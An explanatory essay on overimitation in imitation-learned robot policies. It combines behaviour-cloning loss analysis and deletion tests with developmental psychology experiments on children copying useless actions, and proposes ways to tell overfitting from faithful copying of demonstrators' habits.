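# Overimitation in learned imitation policies: is copying unnecessary actions overfitting, and what reduces it?

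## Imitation learning and unnecessary actions

Imitation learning trains a machine to carry out a task from recordings of a person or another program doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms and self-driving cars, and the same kind of training underlies language models. It is attractive because showing a task is often easier than specifying it. Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that demonstrating a grasp is simple, while designing a formula that scores grasps can be hard.

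Each recording, called a demonstration, lists the situation at each moment (camera images, joint angles) and the action that followed. The person or program that produced it is the demonstrator. Training produces a policy, a model that takes in what has happened so far and outputs the next action. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the main aim of imitation learning as replicating the expert's behaviour, not finding better strategies. It also notes that the exact trajectory matters in some tasks, while in others any route to the same result will do.

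That ambiguity matters because demonstrators do things that serve no purpose, such as hesitating, taking a longer route than necessary, or acting out of habit. A policy that repeats such actions overimitates. The term comes from developmental psychology, where it describes children who repeat actions that are not relevant for the outcome (*The SocialAI School*, 2023). Applied to a machine, it describes only the behaviour and does not imply that the cause is the same as in children.

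Suppose a robot is learning to open a closed box from demonstrations that people recorded by steering its arm with a remote control. In 80% of the recordings they tapped the lid before lifting it, and in the other 20% they lifted it straight away. The lid never sticks, so tapping it doesn't make the box any easier to open. Should we expect a policy trained on these recordings to leave out the tap?

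### Behaviour cloning and its loss

The most widely used method, behaviour cloning, turns imitation into prediction. The model receives a situation from a demonstration and assigns a probability to each action that might come next. Training then adjusts the model so that the action the demonstrator really took gets a higher probability. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is the average negative log-likelihood:

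L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a | s)

The sum runs over the N recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. The model's adjustable numbers are θ, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s. A recorded action adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gave it a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 if the probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The loss therefore increases most when the policy gives a very low probability to something the demonstrator did.

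No term in the formula represents an open box. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) shows that, averaged over the demonstrator's behaviour, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the policy's. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy has the same probabilities as the demonstrators, which for the box means a tap in 80% of runs.

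Foster and colleagues prove a version of this for a limited number of demonstrations. Suppose the model class contains |Π| different policies and the demonstrator's own policy is among them. After n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares the policy's distribution over whole runs with the demonstrator's. The bound tightens as demonstrations accumulate. It holds even for a demonstrator who acts partly at random, and the proof nowhere assumes that the demonstrator is any good at the task. Whether a run contains a tap is a property of the whole run, so under these assumptions the policy's tapping rate has to approach 80% along with everything else.

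No single recording shows the 80% rate, however. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that the learner in imitation learning receives only the action the expert selected, not the probabilities behind it. Each demonstration contains a tap or no tap, so the model has to estimate the rate by pooling many demonstrations. It can overfit if it pools them incorrectly.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the robot will work. The loss measures the policy's errors in situations the demonstrator reached, but when the policy runs, its own actions determine which situations it reaches. A small error can move the arm to a position that no demonstration covered, which makes the next prediction worse. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends testing the policy on complete runs of the task alongside any measure of prediction error.

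### Sequence models, expressivity and overfitting

The lid looks exactly the same after a tap as before it, so a policy that receives only the current camera image cannot detect that the tap has already happened. A sequence model can, because it predicts the next item from a history of observations and actions. The best-known example is the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) traces a shift in robot policies towards this item-by-item ("autoregressive") prediction. Many robot policies also use action chunks, which are short sequences of future actions executed without a new image.

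A model class's expressivity is the range of policies it can represent. It depends partly on how much history a model can use and partly on whether the model can represent several alternative actions at once. From the same starting image, some demonstrators move towards the middle of the lid to tap it and others towards the edge to lift it. A model that outputs a single movement and is trained with squared error learns the average of the two, which may take the arm to a spot where it can neither tap nor lift. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that generative policies avoid this by learning a distribution over action trajectories.

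Experiments usually use network size as a proxy for expressivity. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reports tests where the demonstrator was a network with two layers of 64 neurons and the learners had the same depth but widths from 2 to 64. Cloning worked less well as the learners got smaller, because small networks can't represent the demonstrator's choices well. An inexpressive model may therefore fail to copy the tap, but it may also fail to copy the lifting.

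Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training sample that do not hold in new demonstrations from the same source. Suppose every recording with a red box happens to include a tap, although the demonstrators have no rule about red boxes. A policy that learns to tap every red box has overfitted, because the pattern would disappear with another few hundred recordings. But if the demonstrators tap 80% of boxes regardless of colour, a policy that does the same has not overfitted. It has learned a real habit of the demonstrators, even if the habit is pointless.

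A more expressive model can represent more policies, so it has more ways to overfit to accidental patterns in its training data. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) restates the standard result that a smaller model class lowers the learned predictor's variance, meaning how much it depends on the particular training sample. The paper uses this result to explain why, for one kind of policy, a low-capacity version beat a high-capacity one when data were scarce. The advantage can vanish with plenty of data, and a very expressive model does not necessarily overfit.

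The usual check for overfitting is to compute the loss on held-out demonstrations. If this validation loss rises while training loss keeps falling, the model is overfitting. In robotics, this check is a poor guide to how well the policy works. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies on simulated manipulation tasks, using scripted demonstrators built to resemble human ones. On two tasks, with 10,000 and 30,000 demonstrations, validation loss kept growing, but the success rate generally did not drop. When validation loss was lowest, success was well below its final level. In another experiment, they trained on an endless stream of fresh demonstrations, so the model could not overfit to a fixed sample. Policies with access to history fitted these demonstrations better but performed worse. Park and Levine did not count unnecessary actions, so their evidence on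 overimitation is indirect, but it shows that neither overfitting nor bad behaviour can be safely inferred from the other.

### The deletion test

So far "unnecessary" has been a common-sense judgment, and common sense is unreliable about other people's habits. More exactly, a demonstrated action is unnecessary if removing it does not reduce success, safety or performance on any other stated aim of the task. To test this, an experimenter can list the aims and how to measure each, then run the demonstrated sequence many times with and without the action, from the same starting conditions, and compare the results.

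Research on automated planning has used the same idea for decades. A plan is a list of actions leading to a goal, and *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) gives the standard definition of a redundant action as one that can be removed while the plan remains valid. The "greedy" version of this test, which removes an action together with every later action that depends on it, applies directly to robots. For example, deleting the tap on the lid also requires deleting the motion that lifts the finger afterward, because the finger no longer goes down.

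Testing actions one at a time can also miss unnecessary actions. If a demonstrator turns the box round and then turns it back, removing either turn alone leaves the box facing the wrong way, so each turn looks necessary even though both can be removed together without changing the result. Checking every such combination is infeasible in long plans, because the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as plans grow. *ACPBench* (2024), a set of planning questions for testing language models, covers only single actions and pairs of consecutive actions, which a program can check quickly.

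A deletion test in a planner's model shows exactly whether an action is unnecessary, but on a real robot it gives only a statistical estimate, which is weak at practical sample sizes. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports an experiment with 30 trials per condition, in which each success rate had a margin of error of about 14 to 16 percentage points. A deletion test of that size would not reliably detect an action that prevents one failure in every twenty trials.

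Whether an action is unnecessary also depends on which aims are counted. In the lid example, if the only aims are success, speed and an undamaged box, the tap is unnecessary because it helps with none of them. If people nearby should also know that the robot is about to move, and the tap is how they know, then it is no longer unnecessary, even though the robot and the box are the same. Adding aims can make an unnecessary action necessary but never the reverse, because an action is unnecessary only if removing it makes no aim worse off.

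Time is the aim that people most often leave unstated. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) works through a case in which a user asks why a plan includes an apparently extra trip between two waypoints. The planner finds another plan without the trip, and it takes longer. On success alone the trip was dispensable, and with time on the list it was not. (The planner was free to rearrange everything else, which is a more generous test than simply running what remains.)

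The time limit also affects how much an unnecessary habit lowers a policy's success rate. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, cloned policies from experienced and inexperienced teleoperators, people who control a robot remotely, on a simulated task of placing a square nut on a rod. With 100 demonstrations from each group and a limit of 25 seconds, policies from the inexperienced group succeeded 35% of the time and those from the experienced group 55%. With a limit of 100 seconds, the figures were 52% and 57%, so most of the original gap came from slower policies running out of time. Even with the longer limit, the slower policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time, a difference that scoring only eventual success would miss. On a second task, moving a can between bins, extra time removed much less of the gap, so slowness did not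 explain the whole difference between the groups.

### Pauses, slow execution, detours and looking

The lid tap is the simplest kind of unnecessary action because it is a separate movement that an editor could cut from the demonstration. Other unnecessary behaviour is harder to isolate, and policies do not copy all of it in the same way.

Belkhale and colleagues list pauses, stretches with no movement, among the flaws that occur naturally in demonstrations and make the demonstrator's actions harder to learn. Pauses can be deleted, but slow execution has to be corrected by running the same path faster, because every movement is needed. Policies do copy slow execution. Among successes with a single grasp in the study by Guo and colleagues, the time from grasp to goal was 1.74 times as long in the inexperienced group's demonstrations as in the experienced group's, and the ratio was 1.95 for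 the policies cloned from them.

A detour is a longer path to a place the arm had to reach anyway. The Maniformer team tested detours and pauses together on a real two-armed robot that moved blocks. It trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. From the 0% set to the 80% set, the average wrist path grew by 0.215 metres in the demonstrations and by 0.194 metres in the policies, about 90% as much. The policies reproduced only about 45% of the added jerkiness, and their slow spells longer than 0.3 seconds did not vary consistently with the share of contaminated data. The time from first movement to final release still rose from 25.3 to 32.6 seconds.

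This is close to an ideal experiment on overimitation, because the team controlled how much unnecessary motion the demonstrations contained and measured how much the trained policies produced. But it used one task and one policy model, so it doesn't show whether a smaller model would have copied less. Copying also doesn't explain all of the unnecessary motion, since the policy trained only on clean demonstrations moved its wrist 0.94 metres where the demonstrators had needed 0.83.

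Actions that only gather information are the ones an observer is most likely to mistake for unnecessary. Leaning over to look at a table moves no object, and a video of the task would seem complete without it. In another of the Maniformer team's experiments, a robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block started outside its field of view. When the operators knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the trained policies chose the correct arm 50% and 53% of the time in two versions of the set-up, about the same as guessing. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. In formal planning, *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* treats sensing actions as a separate type and lets later steps depend on what the robot has sensed, which would be impossible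 if the sensing action were removed.

The looking experiment also shows that the deletion test should be applied to the policy rather than the demonstrator. An operator standing beside the table can skip the look and lose nothing, but the policy needs it because it has only the robot's cameras. A pause, by contrast, may be necessary only for the operator, who has to wait for a lagging video feed to catch up with the arm before making the next move. A policy running on the robot has no such feed to wait for. Whether an action is unnecessary therefore depends on the policy that will execute it and the information that policy has, not on the demonstrator's reasons.

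### Two explanations for the same tap

If the trained robot taps the lid and a deletion test confirms that the tap is useless, the policy may be overfitting its sample. In that case, it has learned accidental patterns, like the run of red boxes, and new demonstrations from the same people would expose the mistake. More data should help, and a less expressive model might too.

The policy may instead tap because training scored it on its resemblance to people who tap. In that case, fresh demonstrations would not expose a mistake, because they would contain the tap at the same rate, and more of them would only make the estimate of the 80% rate more precise. The fault, if it is one, lies in the choice of what to imitate or in the decision to train on imitation alone.

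A single policy can do both, tapping boxes at the right overall rate but choosing which ones to tap by a spurious rule. We can't distinguish the two explanations by watching the policy tap. The detour experiment doesn't distinguish them either, because a policy would take the longer path whether it had memorised particular detours or learned detouring as a general habit.

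## How children's overimitation differs from a trained policy's

Developmental psychologists also have trouble telling why a child copies an unnecessary action. A child who copies an adult by tapping a lid before opening a box may think the tap helps, or may know it does nothing and tap anyway to be like the adult. The two cases look the same on video. Psychologists have spent two decades designing experiments to tell them apart, and engineers could run several of those experiments on a trained policy.

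### The transparent box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) compared young chimpanzees with three- and four-year-old children. A demonstrator used a rod to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first knocked on a bolt on top of the box, removed it and pushed the rod into the hole underneath, where it hit a barrier and achieved nothing. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front, pushed the rod in there and pulled out the reward. One version of the box had opaque walls, so an observer couldn't know that the actions on top were useless. Another version had the same mechanism but clear walls, so the barrier was visible.

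The 12 chimpanzees, who lived at a sanctuary in Uganda, watched three demonstrations before their first attempt. Horner and Whiten measured the share of each animal's rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. The median was 59% for the six that began with the opaque box, and it fell to 6% when they moved on to the clear box. The other six began with the clear box and had a median of zero. They mostly continued to ignore the top hole when they moved on to the opaque box, so they had apparently remembered what they saw.

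Seeing inside the box made no such difference to the 16 children. Those who began with the opaque box put a median of 71% of their insertions into the useless hole, and 80% once the walls were clear. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main experiment she told each child to do whatever was necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room, but the children still copied her.

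Horner and Whiten doubted that the children had simply failed to understand the box, because other experiments had shown that children of this age can tell which actions matter. In one, three-year-olds left out a useless action when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it.

*Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) likewise reports that chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results of a demonstration, while children often reproduced the actions. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) summarises research showing that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all drop an action once they identify it as irrelevant. Some researchers therefore suspect that overimitation is unique to humans, but the comparative studies are few, and *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation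 in children* (Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues, 2021) notes possible evidence of it in dogs. The chimpanzees with the opaque box also copied useless actions readily, so the difference between chimpanzees and children concerns actions that an observer can see are useless.

### Copying despite a warning

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the effect and tried hard to eliminate it. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. An adult took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised the children when they identified the "silly" steps. He then opened unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle objects, again with a useless step, told the child to get the toy out however they liked, and left.

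Another 62 children had the same training but opened the objects without first watching anyone do it, and few of them performed the useless steps. Among the children who had watched the adult, the odds of performing the useless step were 147 times as high on one object, 22 times on another and 5 times on the third. Children who had done best at spotting silly actions copied as often as the rest.

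To test whether the children still thought that the adult wanted them to copy him, the experimenter announced that the study was over and gave each child a prize. He then pretended to be in a hurry and asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the toys back. The children still performed the unnecessary steps. The rate fell significantly on only one of the three objects, and even there it was four times the rate among children who had seen no demonstration.

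The adult directly warned another 29 children. He reminded them of the feather, said he might do something equally silly, and told them to do only what they had to. They still copied about as often as the children in the first experiment. However, each child worked on only one of two objects, so there were only about 15 warned children per object. A moderate reduction could easily have gone undetected in groups that small.

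Performing the useless action on a separate object did stop the copying. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, an adult performed a useless action on one half of an object and a useful action on the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. Without the connector, they did not perform it significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration. Even young infants react with surprise when objects seem to affect each other without touching. Lyons and colleagues concluded that the children would not accept an action on one object as a step in opening another.

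### Finger taps and zoo visitors

The puzzle objects were new to the children, who might have misunderstood them even with the mechanism in view. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with objects too simple to misunderstand. In one task, a demonstrator unclipped a box, tapped the top twice with her finger and took off the lid to get a toy duck. The experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Of the children who had watched the demonstrator in person, 70% tapped the box, compared with 31% of those who had watched her on video. Over five such tasks, the children copied an average of 2.9 useless actions after live demonstrations and 1.2 after videos.

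Each child then rated the actions on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. On average, they rated the useless actions as sillier than the necessary ones, and the gap was larger for useless actions they had copied than for those they had left out. This last difference was only just statistically significant, but it is evidence against the idea that children copy a tap because they think it is useful. Older children distinguished more sharply between silly and sensible actions, yet copied more than younger ones. The children gave their ratings after acting, so the ratings don't prove what they thought while tapping.

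Participants in a laboratory know that a demonstration has a purpose, which might encourage copying. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) avoided this in *Social Learning in the Real-World* by placing a transparent puzzle box among the public games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened the box, using some unnecessary steps, in view of somebody at the next game, and then moved on. Of 100 people who saw this and then opened the box themselves, 84 performed some or all of the unnecessary steps, compared with 18 of 121 people who opened it without having seen anyone else do it. Nobody in either group realised it was an experiment, and the adults copied about as much as the children.

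The two groups were not perfectly comparable, because some visitors became controls by reaching the box before the researcher could begin. This is unlikely to explain the gap between 84% and 15%. The 15% shows that some people fiddle with a bolt without having seen anyone else do so. Copying rates are therefore hard to interpret without a control group, for robots as well as people. In the detour experiment, for example, even the policy trained on clean demonstrations moved its wrist further than the demonstrators had.

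### Why children copy useless actions

Lyons and colleagues attribute children's overimitation to mistaken causal beliefs. They think that when a child sees an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, the child automatically takes the action to be part of how the object works. Telling the child to skip unnecessary steps then doesn't help, because the child doesn't think the step is unnecessary. This also explains why the copying stopped when the object's two halves were separated. It does not explain why some children copied a tap that they later called silly.

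A second possibility is affiliation, a wish to be like the demonstrator or to share an experience with them. The gap between live and video demonstrations fits this well. So does an experiment described in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025), in which four- and five-year-olds saw both an efficient and an inefficient way to open a box. They were more likely to use the inefficient way while the adult who had shown it was in the room, and tended to use the efficient one when alone. But affiliation does not easily explain the copying at the zoo, where the demonstrator was a stranger who had walked away.

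Children may also copy a useless action because they think it is a rule. On this view, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain, the child assumes that everyone ought to perform the action and that leaving it out is a mistake. A rule applies even when the child is alone, so this explanation can cover cases that affiliation can't. It also fits children's protests when someone else skips the step, although a child who believed the step was mechanically necessary might protest too. Better evidence comes from studies, reviewed by Rizvanović and colleagues, in which children copied more when an adult's wording presented the same actions as a convention rather than as a means to an end.

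Their own experiment tested a further prediction, that children should copy an action more faithfully when two people perform it together, because this makes it look more like a convention. They showed 101 children aged three to six a useless action performed by one person or by two, with or without a need for coordination. The children copied at similar rates in all conditions. This result is compatible with the normative explanation but doesn't support it.

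Marsh and colleagues suggest that overimitation comes mainly from causal mistakes before age five and from social motives afterwards, but an experiment by Frick and colleagues suggests the division is less sharp. They asked 131 nine- and ten-year-olds to lift a small bucket out of a bottle, which they could do by bending a pipe cleaner into a hook. The children copied a useless step more often when the demonstrator performed it with the pipe cleaner than with a separate piece of string. They also copied more if they had failed at the task beforehand, while a smile from the demonstrator had no effect. Both results would be expected if children copy more when they are less sure what matters. But they could have other causes, because bending a loop in a pipe cleaner is a different action from circling a bottle with string, and the children who had failed were not a random group.

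*A dual-process perspective on over-imitation* argues that neither causal mistakes nor social motives alone can explain overimitation. It proposes that children first copy quickly and without much thought, especially when an action looks like it could work, such as pushing a lever. They deliberate when the action obviously has no physical effect or when they learn that there is another way. Social motives then influence what they decide.

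Schleihauf and Hoehl tested overimitation in five- and six-year-olds. Each child watched one adult tear up another adult's picture and a third comfort the victim. Then either the wrongdoer or the helper showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box, with several unnecessary steps. The children copied both adults equally. Next, the other adult showed the direct way. Copying dropped in both groups, but children who had learned the unnecessary steps from the helper still performed them more than a baseline group did, while children who had learned them from the wrongdoer did not. A wish to affiliate does not easily explain why the children first copied someone they had just watched destroy a picture, and a fixed causal belief does not easily explain why copying dropped after they saw the direct way.

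This account is probably the best available, although its flexibility also makes it harder to refute. It is consistent with *'Over-imitation'* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 published studies, which concludes that overimitation changes with context and is normally useful. It is useful because people learn many practices that work by copying steps they don't understand.

### Running the same tests on a policy

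A policy cloned from Horner and Whiten's demonstrator would probably behave like the children. The demonstrator worked the top of the box every time, whether the walls were clear or opaque, and cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions. Clear walls would change the camera image but not the action to be predicted. The policy would therefore match the children's results without a mistaken belief or a wish to please. None of these studies included a machine, so this is a prediction from how cloning works, but it would be easy to check.

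Many of the children in Marsh's experiment could identify a useless action as silly. An ordinary cloned policy has no output for such a judgment, and its loss is the same whether or not a demonstrated tap helps open the box. An engineer could add a second output that predicts whether the box will open, and train it on attempts with and without the tap. If it correctly predicted that the box opens either way, the network would contain the information that the tap is useless. We should still expect the policy to keep tapping, because nothing in the cloning loss connects the prediction to the choice of action. If every recorded attempt included a tap, the predictor would have no data on untapped boxes and could easily treat the tap as necessary, as Lyons and colleagues think children do.

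The social side of overimitation has only a partial counterpart in cloned policies. A cloned policy gains nothing from being liked, and it doesn't object when another robot skips a step. An agent that learns to imitate because imitation earns a reward is a different case. A cloned policy may still behave differently when somebody is in view. If the demonstrators tapped more often with a supervisor nearby, and the supervisor appears in the images, the policy can learn that association. To test for this, an engineer could measure how often the demonstrators tapped with and without a supervisor, then run the policy in both situations. If the policy's rate changes as theirs did, it has copied them accurately. If theirs stayed constant and the policy's changes, it has either learned a coincidence in the training data or responded badly to an unfamiliar image. The pretence that the experiment was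 over has no equivalent for a robot that receives only camera images and joint angles, neither of which indicates whether a run is a test.

Children are selective even when they overimitate. One of Lyons's puzzle objects contained a cage that the adult turned unnecessarily, sometimes by an awkward handle on top. Of the children who copied the turn after seeing him use that handle, 78% found an easier way to do it. Behavior cloning doesn't favor the easier grip unless some demonstrators used it. The parts of a demonstration that a cloned policy omits depend on what its inputs and architecture allow it to predict. That may be why the Maniformer team's robot reproduced most of the extra distance in its demonstrations but less than half of the extra jerkiness.

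The object in two halves would make a good test of this contrast. One set of demonstrators could tap the lid and another could tap the table beside the box, equally often. Children would probably copy the table tap less often than the lid tap. A cloned policy should copy both taps at the demonstrated rate if the two movements are equally easy to learn.

The children also learned from fewer demonstrations. Lyons's children saw the adult open each object once, while the detour experiment used 100 demonstrations per policy. This comparison overstates how efficiently the children learn, because they already had years of experience with lids and adults. A fairer comparison would use a policy that had already trained on many other tasks and was then given one demonstration.

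In most studies, children have also seen the useless action in every demonstration, rather than in 80% of them. *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly "optimal-" rather than "over-" imitators* criticizes earlier research for this. In the lid example, a child who always followed the majority would tap every box, whereas a cloned policy with enough data should tap about 80% of them. A policy that tapped more than that would be amplifying the habit. *The direct perception hypothesis* gives an anecdote of a child going further than seems reasonable, a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration.

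An engineer could also reproduce Schleihauf and Hoehl's second phase by adding recordings of people opening the box directly and retraining the policy. Its tapping rate should fall roughly in proportion to the new recordings' share of the data, whether a kind person or an unkind one made them. A policy can follow one demonstrator more than another only if its input distinguishes between them or the training gives some recordings more weight.

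It is hard to judge whether a larger model is like an older child, because the human evidence on age is mixed. Toddlers under two overimitate very little, according to *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet*, a Neuroscience News summary of research at Concordia University. Marsh and colleagues found an increase between ages five and eight, but only for live demonstrations, and the zoo study found no difference between children and adults. Upbringing may also matter. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, cite research in which children without formal schooling began to overimitate only at seven. In their own study of French and Serbian children, about a third of those who saw a useless action copied it, boys more often than girls.

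Children gain both causal knowledge and social skill as they grow up, and Marsh and colleagues attribute the increase in copying to social skill. Extra parameters or data don't give a cloned policy a motive to fit in. More data should move its copying rate up or down towards the demonstrators' rate, and more parameters may help it reach that rate or may let it overfit. The increase in copying with age in some groups of children is therefore no reason to expect copying to increase steadily with model size.

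A policy that receives only images cannot be warned about unnecessary actions. If a policy also takes written instructions, an engineer could repeat the feather training with it. The training data would show many household tasks with and without a useless step, and the versions without it would carry the instruction to do only what is necessary. The box with the lid would appear only with the tap. At test, the engineer would present the box with that same instruction. A policy that left out the tap would have applied the instruction to a new object, which the warned children mostly failed to do. A policy that kept tapping would resemble the children, but it might just have had too few examples to connect the instruction with the lid.

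## Testing whether the copying is overfitting

Standard remedies for overfitting won't fix a policy that has accurately copied a habit its demonstrators share. Knowing whether the policy has overfitted or copied accurately therefore helps in choosing a remedy, and the cloning loss leads to different predictions for the two cases.

### What unlimited data would produce

Suppose the demonstrators tap the lid with probability p and the policy taps it with probability q. Averaged over an endless supply of demonstrations, the policy's loss on this one decision is

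L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when the policy taps less often than the demonstrators and positive when it taps more often, so the loss is lowest when q equals p.

When p is 80%, a policy that also taps 80% of the time has an expected loss of 0.500 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms). A policy that taps only 1% of the time is much closer to what the task needs, but its expected loss is 3.69 nats. A policy that taps 99% of the time also does worse than one that matches the demonstrators, with an expected loss of 0.93 nats. The lowest possible expected loss is 0.500 nats rather than zero because nothing in the scene reveals which boxes the demonstrators will tap.

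The same reasoning applies separately to each situation the policy can distinguish, such as runs with and without a supervisor nearby. The policy with the lowest loss reproduces the demonstrators' rate in each situation.

Testing on new recordings gives the same result. Among 1,000 new demonstrations from the same people, about 800 will contain a tap. The policy that rarely taps has a loss of 4.61 nats on each of those, so its average held-out loss will also be about 3.69 nats. Learning to tap therefore lowers the held-out loss as well as the training loss, whereas overfitting would raise the held-out loss. This means that copying a shared habit is not overfitting in the statistical sense, even if the habit is useless.

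### Which errors shrink with more demonstrations

For a limited dataset of n demonstrations, Foster and colleagues prove that the Hellinger distance D between the policy's runs and the demonstrator's satisfies D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n. The bound holds because minimising the cloning loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the candidate policy that makes the observed data most probable.

If the model class contains a million policies (|Π|) and we want 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right-hand side is 33.6/n. A tap is one feature of a run, so the Hellinger distance between two tapping rates can't exceed the distance between the full distributions over runs. With 100 demonstrations, the bound allows any tapping rate above about 25%. With 1,000 it allows rates from 64% to 92%, and with 10,000 from 75% to 84%. These are worst-case limits, and a real policy may be much closer to the demonstrated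 rate. Counting the taps in 1,000 recordings would give the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The policy's expected loss has three parts, and only the third shrinks with more demonstrations. The first is the demonstrators' own unpredictability, which contributes 0.500 nats. The second appears if the model class can't represent what the demonstrators do, as when a policy that receives only the current image has no record of whether it has already tapped. Foster and colleagues exclude this part by assuming that the demonstrator's policy is in the class. The third is the error from having a finite sample, which grows with the logarithm of the class size and falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Overfitting belongs to this part, so more demonstrations reduce it.

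Foster and colleagues also bound how far the policy's score on the task can fall below the demonstrator's. This gap shrinks like 1/n if the demonstrator acts deterministically, but generally only like 1/√n if the demonstrator acts partly at random. The size of the 1/√n term depends on how much the random choices affect the expected score. Tapping does not affect whether the box opens, so if the score counts only open boxes, random tapping does not make the gap shrink more slowly. The policy can therefore match the demonstrators' success rate well before it matches their tapping rate, which makes success alone weak evidence about copying.

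### A quirk from a single recording

Now suppose that in one of 200 recordings the demonstrator accidentally nudges the box sideways while a blue mug is in view. If a policy gives the nudge a probability of 1 in 200, as befits a rare accident, its loss on that recording is 5.3 nats. A more expressive model can link the nudge to the mug. If it gives the nudge a probability of 95% whenever the mug appears, its loss on that recording falls to 0.05 nats, but its loss is 3.0 nats on each new recording that shows the mug and no nudge. This is overfitting, and it also makes the robot perform a useless action.

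Across 200 recordings, training loss improves by an average of only about 0.03 nats per recording, so an engineer watching the average loss could easily miss it.

A policy that memorises everything is harder to detect. Suppose that, for each new box, a policy finds the most similar training recording and does what the demonstrator did there with 99% probability, and that tapping is unrelated to how the scene looks. Since 80% of the recordings contain a tap, the policy taps about 79% of new boxes. This is almost the demonstrators' rate, so counting taps would make it seem that the policy had learned the habit accurately.

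The loss on the tapping decision shows the difference. The memorising policy has a loss of 0.01 nats on training recordings and 1.48 nats on held-out recordings. Its held-out loss is higher because a new demonstrator's choice differs from the choice in the most similar recording 32% of the time. A policy that has learned the general rate has a loss of about 0.50 nats on both sets. A policy that amplifies the habit by tapping 99% of all boxes has a loss of 0.93 nats on both.

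### Running the test on a policy

An engineer can start by counting how often the policy taps in situations that appeared in training and in new ones. The new situations should match the training ones in lighting, box position and anything else that affects behaviour, but should not repeat the incidental details of particular recordings. About 200 runs in each group give a good chance of detecting a difference between tapping rates of 80% and 90%.

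Comparing training and test situations can give a misleading result if other conditions, such as lighting, also differ. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested policies that had learned to pick up a ball with a small robot arm. The demonstrations began with an idle stretch before the operator moved, and some of the trained policies never moved at all. One group were diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a short sequence of actions. These policies started moving in 2 of 50 runs when the lighting was dimmer than in the recordings, and in 16 of 50 when it was brighter. Comparing dim test runs with bright training situations would have made part of the lighting effect look like a failure to generalise.

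The engineer should next compare the policy with people whose recordings were not used in training, working in the same new situations. This requires holding out whole people as well as individual recordings. Suppose eight of ten demonstrators always tap and two never do. A policy with access to history could recognise who is steering from the way the arm moves and predict the tap from that. If the same ten people appear in both the training and test sets, this will look like successful generalisation. The engineer should also compare the tapping rates for each kind of situation, because a policy that taps every red box and few blue ones can have the right average.

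After counting, the engineer can compare training loss with held-out loss. The tap may occupy only a few frames of a long recording, so the comparison should use the frames where the demonstrator either starts to tap or goes straight to lifting. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) similarly filters out errors in task-irrelevant actions, and the remaining held-out error tracks task success in real runs better than the raw error does. To study overimitation, the engineer needs the opposite filter, which keeps the frames around the irrelevant action.

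Adding demonstrations takes more work. If new ones aren't available, the engineer can train on subsets of increasing size, or train two policies on separate halves of the data and check whether they tap the same boxes. Policies that have learned a general habit will tap at the same rate as each other in each scene, even if that rate varies between scenes, whereas policies that have memorised their own recordings will disagree about particular scenes.

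Changing the model's capacity should come last because the result is the hardest to interpret. A small model may stop tapping because it can no longer represent the quirks of individual recordings, or because it can no longer control the arm. The comparison is fair only between models that open the box about equally well.

| Measurement | Shared habit | Memorised quirk | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
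| Copying rate in training and matched new situations | About the same | High where details of the original recording recur, low elsewhere | Above the demonstrators' rate in one or both |
| Policy compared with held-out demonstrators | Same rate in each kind of situation | Policy acts where they rarely do | Policy acts more often than they do |
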